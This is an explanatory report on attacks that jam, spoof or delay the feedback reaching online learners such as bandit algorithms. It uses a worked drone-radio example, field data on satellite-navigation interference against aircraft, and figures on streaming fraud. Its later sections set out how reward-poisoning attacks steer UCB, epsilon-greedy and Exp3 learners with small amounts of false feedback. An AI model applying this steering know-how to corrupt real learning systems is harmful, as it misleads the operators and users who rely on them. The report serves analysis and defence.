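# Jamming, spoofing and delayed feedback as attacks on online learners

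## What does an online learner observe, and how can an attacker interfere?

An online learner keeps learning while it is in use. It tries an option, observes how well it worked, and favours the options that have worked well. Advertising platforms use such learners to pick which advertisement to show, and a radio can use one to pick a frequency. The learner needs no model of the world beforehand, but it does need accurate, timely feedback. An attacker who cannot change the learner's code may still be able to interfere with that feedback.

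Jamming blocks a signal, so an action fails or its feedback never arrives. Spoofing replaces a true signal with a false one that the receiver accepts. A delay attack holds back or reorders true feedback without changing its content. "Informational attack" is a convenient label for all three, but not a standard term. Machine learning theorists have written mostly about false rewards, while control engineers have written mostly about false sensor readings and commands.

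### The learning loop

In each round, the learner first sees a context, which is information about the situation. It then picks one of K options, observes a reward (here a number between 0 and 1) and updates its estimates for the next round.

In the simplest setting, the bandit problem, the learner repeatedly chooses among the same options and sees only the result of the one it chose. The name comes from "one-armed bandits", or slot machines, so each option is called an arm. In reinforcement learning, a choice also changes the situation the learner faces next, called the state. Most of the theory of attacks starts from bandits. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) explains that bandit problems isolate the difficulty that arises when a learner's own decisions determine which rewards it observes.

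A drone has to send one packet in each of 10,000 time slots and can use any of five radio channels. Packets get through with probability 0.8 on the first channel and 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 on the others, but the drone does not know these rates. When a packet arrives, the ground station returns an acknowledgement and the drone records a reward of 1. Otherwise it records 0. The context is the drone's position, which it gets from satellite navigation such as GPS. Interference can vary with position, but in the basic version of this example the five rates hold along the whole route, so the drone can ignore its position.

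Even in this small problem, a learner has to keep trying arms that look worse, in case they are not. Suppose the drone instead tries each channel once and then always uses the one with the best average. The best channel fails its single trial one time in five. If it fails and another channel succeeds, the drone never uses the best channel again, because that channel's average stays at zero while the other's stays above zero. This happens in about 18% of runs.

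The usual measure of how well it handles this is regret, the reward lost over a horizon of T rounds compared with always playing the best arm. A drone that always used the first channel would deliver about 8,000 packets. One that chose at random would deliver about 5,200, for a regret of 2,800. Each wrong choice adds to the regret by the gap, which is the difference in average reward between the best arm and the arm played. A slot on the second channel adds 0.2 of a packet, and a slot on the fifth adds 0.5.

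Zero regret is unrealistic, because a learner has to try other arms to find the best one. Theorists instead ask for sublinear regret, which grows more slowly than the horizon T. If regret grows in proportion to T, the learner loses as much per round after a million rounds as after a thousand, so it has in effect failed to learn. When regret grows like √T, a horizon a hundred times longer brings only ten times the regret, and the loss per round shrinks towards zero. A successful attack often pushes a learner from sublinear regret back to linear regret.

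### Two standard learners

UCB (upper confidence bound) plays the arm with the highest optimistic estimate. *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) analyses a version called UCB1, in which the estimate for an arm is its average reward so far plus a bonus of √(2 ln t / n), where t is the current round and n is the number of times the learner has played that arm. The bonus shrinks as the learner plays the arm more. As *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) points out, an arm can therefore have the highest estimate either because its rewards have been high or because the learner has hardly explored it.

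Suppose that by slot 1,000 the drone has used the first channel 600 times with an average of 0.8 and the second 100 times with an average of 0.6. The bonuses are 0.15 and 0.37, so the second channel scores 0.97 against the first channel's 0.95, and the drone tries the second again despite its lower average. Such choices become rare over time. For rewards between 0 and 1, Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer proved that UCB1 plays an inferior arm on average at most 8 ln T / gap² times, plus a constant of about 4.3. For the drone, this limit is about 1,850 slots on the second channel and about 300 on the fifth, where the wider gap makes the inferiority clear sooner. Total regret is at most about 952.

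That bound assumes that rewards are stochastic, meaning that each arm draws its rewards from a fixed distribution. The other standard assumption is that rewards are adversarial, meaning that they may follow any sequence, including one that an opponent has chosen. UCB1 is deterministic, so an opponent who knows the algorithm and its history can compute which arm it will play next. The opponent could then assign a reward of 0 to that arm and 1 to the rest. Over 10,000 rounds with five arms, the learner would earn nothing, while the rewards of at least one arm would total 8,000 or more.

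Exp3 gets round this by randomising. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, developed it for problems such as choosing a route through a communication network, where no fixed distribution may describe the costs. The algorithm keeps a weight for each arm, all equal at the start, and goes through the following steps in every round:

1. It turns the weights into probabilities, and mixes in a small amount γ of uniform random choice so that no arm's probability falls to zero.
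2. It draws an arm from those probabilities and observes the reward.
3. It divides the reward by the probability with which it had chosen that arm.
4. It multiplies the arm's weight by an exponential function of the result.

The division corrects for the fact that the learner sees some arms much less often than others, so the estimated reward of every arm is right on average. With γ at about 0.022, the theorem's recommended value for the drone, a success on a channel with probability 0.2 counts as 5 and raises that channel's weight by about 2%. A success on a channel with probability 0.02 counts as 50 and raises the weight by about 24%. An attacker who forges a single success therefore raises an arm's weight by a much larger percentage if the arm is rarely used than if it is popular.

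For any sequence of rewards fixed in advance, Exp3's expected regret is at most 2.63√(TK ln K). For the drone this bound is about 746, which is lower than UCB1's, but at a million slots the bounds are about 7,460 for Exp3 and 1,420 for UCB1. Actual regret can be well below these bounds, but simulations also suggest that Exp3's protection against arbitrary rewards leads to higher long-run regret when the rewards come from fixed distributions. In tests on two arms with success rates of 0.5 and 0.6, *PAC-Bayes-Bernstein Inequality for Martingales and its Application to Multiarmed Bandits* (2011) reports that Exp3's regret was comparable to UCB's or lower in the short run and worse in the long run, with the longest runs lasting ten million rounds.

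Both ideas also apply to larger problems. For example, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how optimism extends from bandits to reinforcement learning, where the learner keeps an optimistic estimate for each state-action pair.

### A common notation for interference

In round t the learner's choice produces a true reward r_t. On its way back to the learner, that reward passes along a path where an attacker may do any of three things to it:

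- erase it, so that the learner receives nothing;
- change it by an amount c_t, so that the learner receives r_t + c_t;
- hold it for d_t rounds, so that the learner receives it in round t + d_t.

An attacker who could do all this without limit could defeat any learner, so theorists give the attacker a budget. Let J be the number of rounds whose feedback the attacker erases. The corruption budget C is the total amount by which the attacker changes rewards over all rounds. The total delay D is the sum of how many rounds late each piece of feedback arrives.

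The three budgets have different units, so equal values do not mean equal effort or harm. Flipping one of the drone's acknowledgements between success and failure uses 1 unit of C. Erasing 5% of the feedback gives J = 500. Delaying every acknowledgement by 50 slots gives a D of about 500,000, though each message still arrives intact. The shared notation is only a way to organise the results on erasure, corruption and delay. These results come from different papers with different assumptions and are not cases of one general theorem.

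The boundaries between the three attacks depend partly on how the learner handles a missing acknowledgement. The drone records 0 when no acknowledgement comes. If an attacker jams the acknowledgement of a packet that did arrive, the drone records a failure, just as it would after a forged failure notice with c_t = −1. Late acknowledgements have the same effect if the drone stops waiting after a few slots. A learner that could distinguish a missing acknowledgement from a reported failure would skip the update and lose one observation instead of recording a false one.

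### Target, knowledge, timing and goal

A full description of a threat has to specify both the attacker's budget, which limits how much the attacker can do, and the signal the attacker reaches. *Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience* (Huang, Huang and Zhu, 2021) sorts attacks on reinforcement learners by whether they target the reward, the sensing of the state, or the actuator that carries out the action. Combining these three targets with jamming, spoofing and delay gives nine cases, all of which the drone could meet.

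| Target | Jamming | Spoofing | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | The acknowledgement never arrives | The drone accepts a forged acknowledgement for a lost packet | The acknowledgement arrives many slots late |
| Context or state | The drone has no satellite position | The drone computes a false position | The drone works from an old position |
| Action | The packet fails on the chosen channel | The radio transmits on a channel that the learner did not choose | The radio changes channel several slots late |

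Attacks on the action are easy to overlook because they corrupt the learner's records without changing any message sent to it. If the radio transmits on the fourth channel when the learner chose the first, the acknowledgement is genuine, but the learner credits it to the wrong arm. Huang and colleagues note that a learner that does not notice will learn from corrupted experience. The budget C counts only changes to rewards, so it does not measure falsified actions or false positions. For spoofed states, Huang and colleagues instead propose a map that gives, for each true state, the probability of every state the learner might see in its place.

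In a 2021 survey of the field, most papers dealt with falsified rewards. Very few studied jamming of any of the three signals, although jamming and other denial-of-service attacks are among the most common attacks on networked systems.

Studies differ widely in how much knowledge they give the attacker. In some of the work that Huang and colleagues review, the attacker has almost complete information about the learning process. In *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (Ma and Zhou, 2023), the attacker knows only how fast the learner's regret grows, not the true losses in advance or which algorithm the learner runs. Results for a well-informed attacker are useful as a worst case, but an attack that requires little knowledge is more worrying because more people could carry it out.

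Much of the theory depends on when the attacker acts. A weak attacker must decide how to falsify the feedback before the learner draws its current choice, while a strong attacker decides after seeing that choice. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, model the weak case in four steps. First the learner sets a probability for each arm, and then each arm draws its true reward. The attacker, who knows the probabilities, the true rewards and the whole history, can alter any of the rewards. The learner then draws an arm and sees its altered reward. Ma and Zhou model a strong attacker, which sees the chosen arm and the resulting loss, and changes the loss before the learner observes it.

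A weak attacker has to decide which channel's feedback to falsify before knowing which channel the drone will use, while a strong attacker can wait for the transmission. Randomising helps against the weak attacker, because much of the falsified feedback is for channels the drone does not use, but it gives no such protection against the strong one. UCB1 does not randomise, so a weak attacker who has followed its history can predict its next choice and be almost as effective as a strong one.

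The two models also define the budget differently, which makes their numbers hard to compare. Lykouris and colleagues add up the largest change to any arm's reward in each round, whether or not the learner played that arm. Ma and Zhou add up only the changes to the arms the learner played. If an attacker is prepared to falsify the first channel in every slot, Lykouris and colleagues' total grows in nearly every slot, while Ma and Zhou's grows only when the drone uses that channel.

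Finally, some attackers want to cause general harm, which regret measures well. Others want the learner to settle on a particular arm, and they can succeed even when regret is low. Ma and Zhou give the example of two products that attract clicks equally well. A seller who tricks a recommender into always showing the first gains a great deal, but the recommender loses nothing because no alternative would have earned more. Similarly, an eavesdropper who can listen to only one of a drone's two equally good channels could steer the drone onto that channel without raising its regret.

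### The control engineers' classes

Control engineers faced a similar problem earlier, in factories and power grids. In their standard model, sensors send readings over a network to a controller, which sends commands back to the machinery. *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) describes each attack by three things: what the attacker knows about the system, what data the attacker can read, and what the attacker can disrupt. Three common classes of attack fit this description as follows.

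Denial of service stops readings or commands from reaching their destination. The simplest version blocks each message with a fixed probability, and the attacker needs no knowledge of the system and no ability to read its traffic. False data injection adds an error to the readings or commands. Teixeira and colleagues study one variety, bias injection, in which the attacker introduces a constant error slowly enough to avoid an alarm. This requires limited knowledge of how the system behaves. In a replay attack, the attacker records genuine data and later substitutes the recording for current data. The attacker must be able to read and overwrite the same data streams but needs no model of the system.

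Denial of service corresponds to jamming, and false data injection corresponds to spoofing. Replay is harder to classify. The recorded values were once true, as in a delay attack, but the receiver mistakes them for current readings, as in spoofing. The effect depends on whether the receiver can tell which moment a message belongs to. If the drone's acknowledgements carry packet numbers that an attacker cannot alter, the drone can match a replayed acknowledgement to its original packet and treat it as late. Without such numbers, the drone may credit the acknowledgement to the channel it used most recently and record a false reward, even though the message's content is true.

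Delay has no class of its own in this scheme. Teixeira and colleagues leave ordinary packet loss and delay out of their model to concentrate on malicious corruption. *Intelligent Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems and Critical Infrastructures* (2025) separates jitter (irregular delay), data loss and data injection, which is close to the division into delay, jamming and spoofing. However, it uses "denial of service" differently, to mean interrupting the physical process, such as a water supply, which an attacker might achieve by any of the three methods. The older classes are still in use. *AquaSense-ICS* (2026), a dataset for detecting attacks on water-quality monitoring, contains 14 attack segments: seven of replay, two of denial of service, two of false data injection and three of slow drift.

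Bandit papers usually limit the attacker with a budget, while control papers usually require stealth. A detector compares each reading with what a model of the machinery predicts, and the attacker has to keep the difference below the level that triggers an alarm. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (Anand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work and identifies two standard attackers, one who does as much damage as possible without triggering the alarm and one who does so by corrupting as few components as possible. It illustrates the second with an electric motor, whose speed and torque have to stay within a known relation, so an attacker who falsifies the speed reading must also falsify the torque reading to avoid detection.

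A bandit learner has much less to check its feedback against. Even without an attacker, the drone's best channel would fail about 2,000 times in 10,000 slots, and a single forged failure looks like a real one. Only a long run of failures would stand out. Teixeira and colleagues call missing data trivially detectable, but add that an operator may attribute it to a poor network.

False readings can also harm an online learner after they stop, whereas a controller with fixed rules goes back to normal once true readings return. Huang and colleagues distinguish attacks during training, which lead a system to learn a bad policy, from attacks during execution, which cause it to malfunction immediately. An online learner trains while it executes, so one false reading can do both kinds of damage. It can also make correction less likely, because a learner that underestimates an arm plays it less and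 collects less of the evidence that would raise its estimate.

### Why an "adversarial bandit" guarantee does not cover false feedback

Adversarial bandit algorithms such as Exp3 have a regret bound that holds for any sequence of rewards, including one picked by an attacker. The attacker in that theorem sets the real rewards. If the attacker assigns a 0 to the first channel, the packet is really lost, and a drone is right to move to another channel. A spoofer changes the rewards the learner sees but not the real ones, so the bound applies to the rewards the learner saw and does not guarantee low regret on the real rewards.

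Ma and Zhou make this precise for an attacker who sets a schedule of false losses in advance and shows the learner the scheduled value for whichever arm it plays. Since a bandit learner sees only the value for the arm it played, the algorithm runs just as it would if the false losses were real. Its usual guarantee therefore holds in full for the false losses.

The drone example shows how little this guarantee can help. Suppose an attacker makes every packet sent on the first channel look lost. The rates Exp3 observes are then 0, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, so the second channel looks best. Each slot on the first channel adds 0.6 to the observed regret. The bound of 746 therefore allows at most about 1,240 such slots on average, and the drone spends the other 8,760 or so on channels that are truly worse by at least 0.2. Its true regret is at least 1,750. Over a million slots it is at least 197,000,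 or nearly 0.2 per slot, with no sign of levelling off. The bound on observed regret still holds, and the lower that regret is, the more reliably Exp3 avoids the best channel.

The measured size of the attack depends on the counting method. Under Ma and Zhou's method, falsified feedback counts only in slots where the drone used the first channel and the packet got through, for a total of less than 1,000 units on average. Under the method of Lykouris and colleagues, every slot in which the first channel would have worked counts as one unit, for a total of about 8,000.

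Papers on corrupted rewards differ in whether they measure regret on the true rewards or the corrupted ones. Lykouris and colleagues use the corrupted ones. As they count C, the attacker can change the total reward of any arm by at most C, and the total the learner collects by at most C. The true regret can therefore exceed the measured regret by at most 2C. Suppose the attacker's schedule is fixed in advance. If C is 100, the drone's true regret under Exp3 is at most 746 + 200 = 946, so the ordinary guarantee is still useful. If C is 8,000, the bound is more than 16,000, which is uninformative because even a drone that used the worst channel in every slot would lose only 5,000.

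## How often are real systems jammed, spoofed or fed false feedback?

Much of the field evidence on jamming and spoofing comes from aviation. Airliners broadcast the positions they compute from satellite signals, so ground stations can detect when many of them lose their position or report an impossible one. The best counts of false rewards come from music streaming, where a fake play can look like evidence of a satisfied listener.

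### Why satellite signals are easy to block and imitate

A navigation satellite broadcasts the time and its position in orbit. A receiver compares the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites to work out its own position and the time. The satellites are about 20,000 km up, and a signal's strength falls with the square of the distance, so the signal is very weak at the ground. A transmitter 20 km from the receiver is a thousand times nearer, so it needs only a millionth of the satellite's power to produce an equally strong signal there.

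A jammer adds so much noise that the receiver can no longer pick out the satellites' signals. In 2025 six countries around the Baltic submitted measurements of such interference to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, which reproduced them in *Infraction of the Convention on International Civil Aviation by the Russian Federation* (2025). Even the weakest interference was about ten times as strong as the strongest satellite signal. Most of it fell in a band that GPS shares with its European, Russian and Chinese counterparts, so switching a receiver to another system would not necessarily avoid it.

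Spoofing is possible because the format of civil navigation signals is public and most of them carry no cryptographic proof of who sent them, so a receiver may accept a well-formed counterfeit. ICAO's *Global Navigation Satellite Systems (GNSS) Radio Frequency Interference (RFI)*, a working paper of July 2025, notes that the correction signals that make satellite positions more accurate are unencrypted and may also be open to falsification. ICAO expected its standards for authenticating Galileo, the European system, to apply only from 2029.

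Spoofing can falsify the receiver's clock as well as its position, since both come from the same signals. According to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's bulletin *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (revised July 2026), pilots usually notice jamming at once because systems stop working, while spoofing may take longer to detect and is therefore the greater safety risk. If the drone in the channel example loses its position, it can still choose a channel, but if it accepts a false position, it may credit its results to the wrong place.

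### Flights that broadcast poor positions

Poland, Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia, Finland and Sweden counted 122,607 flights affected by interference in their airspace between January and April 2025, or about 1,000 a day. The monthly count rose from 23,438 in January to 41,282 in April. The share of flights affected there rose from about 7.5% in May 2024 to 27.4% in April 2025, and passed 42% in some areas.

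Clear cases of spoofing were much rarer. Over four months, the countries traced false positions on 293 flights to a spoofer at Rostov, in southern Russia. The aircraft broadcast more than 21,000 positions that put them on a circular path around the city. The countries also had data on other spoofers, so 293 is not the total for the region.

These counts rely on a quality score that each aircraft broadcasts with its position. The score runs from 0, for a position that could be off by more than 20 nautical miles, to 11, for one accurate to within 7.5 metres. EASA (2026) uses the score to compile its own weekly list of affected regions. It treats 7 as the boundary between good and bad scores, and looks for several aircraft with bad scores in the same area. Each aircraft must also have broadcast good scores for long enough earlier in the flight, which helps to rule out faulty equipment. EASA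 looks for spoofing by checking for jumps between positions that no aircraft could have flown. On 25 November 2026 the list named 49 regions affected in the previous 30 days, from Ankara to Yangon.

The method misses some interference. An aircraft jammed from take-off has no earlier good scores, so the rule excludes it. A spoofer who gradually shifts an aircraft's apparent position produces no impossible jump. The data also come from aircraft in flight, which limits their use to anyone interested in drones. Barodzka (2026), in *ADS-B Data Analysis for GNSS Interference Mapping*, warns that public maps made from these broadcasts do not show conditions at ground level, and that users who assume they do may become complacent.

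For a learner, the share of rounds with missing or false data would be more useful than a count of affected flights. A drone with 10,000 slots to fill might lose its position for ten of them or for nearly all, and either way it would count as one affected flight.

### Losses that aircraft record and events that pilots report

IATA, the airlines' trade body, collects two kinds of data that give very different numbers. One comes from aircraft equipment, which logs every loss of GPS whether or not anyone reports it. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) gives 30.9 losses per 1,000 flights in 2022, 39.9 in 2023, 56.1 in 2024 and 57.1 in 2025. The 2025 figure is provisional and may rise as late data arrive. Business Today's *IATA sounds alert on GPS jamming spike* (2025) gave 59 for 2025, but that was an estimate made before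 the year ended.

The rate has nearly doubled since 2022, but almost all of the increase came before 2025. One flight can lose GPS several times, so the 2025 rate of 5.7% is not the share of flights affected. Solar storms and reflected signals can also cause losses, so not every loss was an attack. The rate is also a poor measure of spoofing, because a successfully spoofed receiver still has a signal and may record no loss. IATA is developing a separate measure for spoofing.

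IATA's other source is incident reports, which airlines submit voluntarily. IATA's *GPS Signal Interference* (2025) counted 36,253 reported events from January 2023 to September 2024, or 0.77 per 1,000 flights. Aircraft equipment recorded losses at 50 to 70 times that rate over roughly the same period. The two programmes don't cover identical flights or define events in the same way, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap, so most interference evidently goes unreported.

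European data show a similar pattern. Gerhard Berz, head of navigation at EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, presented *GNSS Vulnerabilities and Emerging Threats* (Berz, 2026) at an ICAO workshop in September 2026. It compares pilots' reports with the jamming and spoofing that monitoring detected. From December 2025 to May 2026, pilots reported between 2.6% and 8.1% of the detected events each month.

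Such low and variable reporting makes growth figures hard to interpret. IATA (2026) announced in March that between 2023 and 2025 reported jamming rose by 67% and reported spoofing nearly tripled, rising by 193%. But the highest monthly reporting rate in Berz's data is about three times the lowest. If reporting to IATA varied as much, reported spoofing could have tripled with no change in the number of attacks. The recorded loss rate, which does not depend on pilots' willingness to report, rose by 43% over the same two years. This supports a real increase in GPS disruption but cannot confirm the spoofing figure.

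Official guidance also affects the counts. EASA tells airlines that they may stop reporting jamming that had no effect on safety, because the reports had become a burden and added little new information. It still wants every spoofing event reported. An airline that does so will report less jamming even if it encounters just as much, and spoofing will make up a larger share of its reports.

The United States has less monitoring to compare the reports with. *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*, a November 2026 report by GAO, the congressional audit office, found that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has no real-time monitoring and can investigate incidents only after someone reports them. FAA officials blamed tight budgets.

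### Effects that outlast the interference

Aircraft receivers do not always recover when they leave the affected area. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that receivers often took more than 30 minutes to recover. Berz cites an analysis of 397 transatlantic flights that had first encountered spoofing over the Black Sea. About 74% broadcast acceptable scores after leaving the area, but about 10% were still broadcasting a score of 0 when they reached the Atlantic.

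These aircraft were not learning from the false data, so the delay comes from the receiver and the equipment connected to it. A learner would also have to correct its estimates. If a drone's receiver takes half an hour to recover, the drone keeps recording results under the wrong context during that time.

### Who causes the interference?

IATA says military forces are the most significant source of deliberate interference with civil aviation. In the Baltic case, the UN's telecommunications agency concluded that the interference came from Russian territory, and Russia did not reply when ICAO asked for a response. *ICAO Assembly*, from Latvia's Civil Aviation Agency, reports that ICAO's member states later found that Russia had violated the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation.

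ICAO's July 2025 working paper concludes that interference in or near conflict zones did not appear to be aimed at civil aviation, but adds that many other incidents have no connection with a conflict. Some of these are accidental. In March 2021, maintenance staff on a private yacht in the Netherlands switched on a jammer meant to keep photographers' drones away. According to Berz, it affected 93 aircraft and disrupted air traffic in three countries for a few hours. GAO describes a truck driver who accidentally interfered with GPS equipment at Newark Airport in 2012. It also describes a 2022 spoofing incident around Dallas that delayed more than 230 departures.

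The attackers in bandit theory are much better informed than the operator of a military jammer. Even the weak attacker knows the learner's history and the probability of each arm. An operator who jams every receiver within range knows nothing about any particular drone's learning. The operator may still do great damage by blocking the signal for hours, but will not concentrate on the rounds that matter most for learning. The aviation record shows that the means of jamming and spoofing are widely available and regularly used, but it contains no example of an attacker using them to steer a learning algorithm.

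### False plays and clicks

Streaming fraud is closer to the attacks in bandit theory. If a music service's recommender treats each play as a reward, a fake play is a forged reward. The usual motive is money. GBH's *AI-generated music is here to stay* (2025) describes people who create fake artists, use bots to play their tracks and collect the payouts.

The French streaming service Deezer has published some of the most detailed figures. Its release *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that up to 85% of the streams of fully AI-generated tracks were fraudulent in 2025. The 85% is a peak, since the share varied by month, according to an earlier release (Deezer, 2026). Across the whole catalogue, 8% of streams were fraudulent.

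Most of that fraud did not involve AI-generated music. Fully AI-generated tracks account for only 1–3% of Deezer's streams. Even if they made up 3% and 85% of those plays were fake, the fake plays would be about 2.6% of all streams, less than a third of the 8%.

Deezer keeps AI-generated tracks out of its recommendations, so fake plays cannot get them recommended. It also withholds royalties on any stream it identifies as fraudulent, whether or not the music is AI-generated. But withholding royalties does not in itself remove the play from the data a recommender learns from. To protect its recommender, a service also has to filter that data, and it can filter only the fraud it detects.

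A study commissioned by France's culture minister gives a lower estimate for an earlier year. The Centre national de la musique, a public body for the music industry, carried out the study and announced the results in *Fake streams, real phenomenon* (2023). The Brussels Times' *New study highlights extent of fake music streaming* reports that 1–3% of streams in France in 2021 were false, or 1 to 3 billion plays of more than 30 seconds. The centre's president thought the true number was much higher, because many fake plays escape detection. The difference from Deezer's 8% is not good evidence of growth. According to the centre's summary of the study (2023), Deezer, Spotify and Qobuz used such different detection methods that even their results within the study were hard to compare.

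The study also found agencies that sold fake plays, at about €150 for a pack of 10,000 to 20,000. If a recommender counted each play as a reward of 1, one pack would supply at least 10,000 units of the corruption budget C, so cost alone does not rule out a large C. In the drone example, an attacker kept Exp3 off its best channel for most of the 10,000 slots by changing fewer than 1,000 acknowledgements. The same number of false signals would have much less effect on a large streaming service, which has far more genuine feedback than the drone and discards some of the fakes.

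Fake clicks can similarly mislead a learner that selects advertisements. An advertisement with many fake clicks looks popular, so the learner shows it more often. The streaming percentages do not apply to advertising, where payments and filters are different.

Most of this fraud would be profitable even if no algorithm learned from it, because the money comes from royalties. Some customers also want a higher place in the charts, according to The Brussels Times, which is closer to the goal of making a learner favour a particular arm. None of these figures measures how much fake plays changed what a service recommended.

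### Is there a record of deliberate delay?

None of these aviation or streaming records documents anyone withholding true feedback to mislead a system. The closest case is a side effect of spoofing that EASA lists as possible, in which a false clock leads a system to discard messages between pilots and air traffic controllers. The messages are genuine and may arrive promptly, but the system rejects them, presumably because their time stamps look wrong. In this report's terms, the spoofing then has the effect of jamming, because the receiver loses the messages.

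The lack of recorded delay attacks is weak evidence that they are rare, because these counts would be unlikely to reveal them. The aviation methods check for lost signals, poor position scores and impossible jumps. The streaming services check for plays that no real listener made, so they would probably miss a genuine play that reached the recommender a day late.

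## How much false feedback does it take to steer a learner?

An attacker who alters rewards on their way to a bandit learner can often steer it with very little falsification. The total amount falsified can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of rounds, even while the learner chooses an inferior arm in nearly every round. The attacker must falsify much more if the target arm is very bad or the attack starts late.

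### Why the learner does most of the work

Suppose a strong attacker, who acts after seeing the drone's choice, wants it to use its second channel (success rate 0.6) instead of its first (0.8). The attack goes as follows:

1. When the drone uses the first channel, the attacker reports some or all of the successes as failures, until the channel's average falls below 0.6.
2. The second channel now looks better, so the drone moves to it.
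3. The attacker leaves the second channel's acknowledgements alone, and they confirm that it works 60% of the time.
4. UCB1's bonus for rarely used arms sends the drone back to the first channel now and then. The attacker falsifies those results too, and the visits become rarer.

The attacker therefore needs to falsify feedback only when the drone tries the first channel, and a good learner seldom tries an arm that looks bad. Under attack, the first channel looks inferior, so UCB1 plays it at most about 8 ln T / gap² times, where the gap is the target's average of 0.6 minus the first channel's falsified average. The total change to the feedback is the number of these plays times the average change per play, so it grows with ln T.

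| Reported average of the first channel | Apparent gap | Plays in 10,000 slots, at most | Average change per play | Total change, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 1,842 | 0.4 | 737 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 205 | 0.8 | 164 |

The bound's small constant adds about four plays, or two to three units, to each row. The larger false report requires less total change to the feedback. It doubles the change per play but triples the apparent gap, so the drone needs only a ninth as many plays to reject the channel.

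These are upper bounds, and the attacker probably needs much less false feedback. When a channel always fails, UCB1 returns to it only while its bonus, √(2 ln t / n), exceeds the second channel's score, which is usually at least 0.6. That allows only about 51 plays in 10,000 slots, which would take about 41 units of false feedback.

Even 164 units is small compared with the drone's loss. The drone uses the first channel at most about 209 times and loses at least 0.2 of a packet in each remaining slot, so its regret is at least about 1,960. Without the attack, its regret would be at most 952. Over a million slots, the attacker's bound rises only to about 246 units, while the drone's loss rises to about 200,000 packets.

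Pushing the drone off its best channel is easier than making it settle on the target. The third channel's rate of 0.5 is so close to 0.6 that the bound would allow thousands of plays on it in 10,000 slots. To make sure the drone settles on the second channel, an attacker can report every success on the other four as a failure. This takes at most about 420 units, and the drone then spends an average of more than 9,100 slots on the target.

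Making the second channel look better instead would require the attacker to raise its average by more than 0.2, by altering the feedback in every slot in which the attack worked. The total change would be about 2,000 units in 10,000 slots and would grow in proportion to the number of slots.

### Attackers who know less

The attacker in this example knows every channel's success rate. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) shows that an attacker can succeed without that knowledge. The attacker keeps the same running averages as the learner. Each time the learner plays an arm other than the target, the attacker subtracts just enough from the reward to hold that arm's average below the target's by a safety margin, in case the target has been lucky so far. Subtracting a fixed amount from every reward on the other arms would work only if the amount exceeded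 the largest gap, which the attacker does not know.

They first applied this to epsilon-greedy, a learner that plays the arm with the highest average except in a small, shrinking share of rounds, when it picks an arm at random. Under attack, the learner picks the target whenever it is not choosing at random. The expected number of random choices grows with ln T, and so does the total amount by which the attacker changes the rewards. Against UCB, the attacker adds a margin, Δ₀, to outweigh the exploration bonus. With high probability, the learner then plays the target in all but (K − 1)(2 + 9σ² ln T / Δ₀²) rounds, where σ measures the noise in the rewards.

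Jun and colleagues tested both attacks in simulations with two arms. Epsilon-greedy played the inferior target arm in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds, compared with 6 without the attack. UCB played it in all but 2 of 10 million rounds, compared with 156 without the attack. The attacker falsified UCB's rewards mostly near the start. The simulated rewards followed a normal distribution, which has no lower limit, so the attacker could make a single false reward as low as necessary. Jun and colleagues acknowledge that bounded rewards would need a new analysis.

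That attacker must still know which algorithm the learner runs. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) removes this requirement as well. Its attacker records the true rewards and calculates a cautious upper estimate of each other arm's lead over the target. Whenever the learner plays one of those arms, the attacker subtracts that arm's estimate from the reward. The target then looks like the best arm, so any algorithm with logarithmic regret will find it. The total amount subtracted is again logarithmic with high probability.

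An attacker who doesn't know the learner's algorithm may need more false feedback. In simulations of 100,000 rounds, the universal attack needed slightly more than the tailored one against epsilon-greedy and much more against UCB. A likely reason is that the universal attack leaves the other arm only a little below the target, so UCB keeps trying that arm. The drone's attacker also needed more false feedback when reporting 0.4 than when reporting 0.

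Liu and Shroff conclude that no good stochastic bandit algorithm is immune to this attacker. Algorithms that resist false rewards avoid this result because they are designed for a weak attacker.

They also considered a learner that updates in batches, such as a news site that records clicks all day and updates its recommendations overnight. The attacker edits the stored rewards just before the update, and finding the smallest sufficient edit is a standard optimisation problem. They ran 1,000 trials with five arms and 1,000 stored rounds. The attacks aimed only to control the learner's next choice, and all of them succeeded. They measured the edits by the square root of their summed squares, divided by the same measure for the original rewards. This ratio stayed below 10% for epsilon-greedy, 2% for UCB and 5% for Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible value for each arm at random and plays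 the arm with the highest draw.

### Learners built for hostile rewards

Exp3's guarantee did not protect the drone from false feedback. Ma and Zhou showed how to steer any adversarial bandit algorithm that has sublinear regret, using false losses that stay between 0 and 1, where a loss is 1 minus the reward. In the simplest attack, the attacker reports a loss of 1 for every arm except the target and leaves the target's losses unchanged.

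Suppose the target arm's true loss is always at least ρ below 1. Each play of another arm then adds at least ρ to the regret the learner observes. If the algorithm guarantees that this regret grows no faster than T^a, the learner can make only about T^a / ρ such plays, up to a constant. The attacker falsifies feedback only in those rounds. For Exp3, a is ½, so the amount of false feedback grows roughly as √T, which is faster than logarithmic growth, but the share of rounds attacked still shrinks toward zero. A stronger regret guarantee reduces the false feedback needed, because a learner with lower regret spends fewer rounds on arms that look bad.

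In the first test, the target arm had a loss of 0.5 in every round and the other arm had a loss of 0. Over a million rounds, Exp3 chose the target about 1.5% of the time without an attack and 98.5% of the time under attack. The attacker changed the losses by a total of about 14,500 units, or roughly 0.015 per round.

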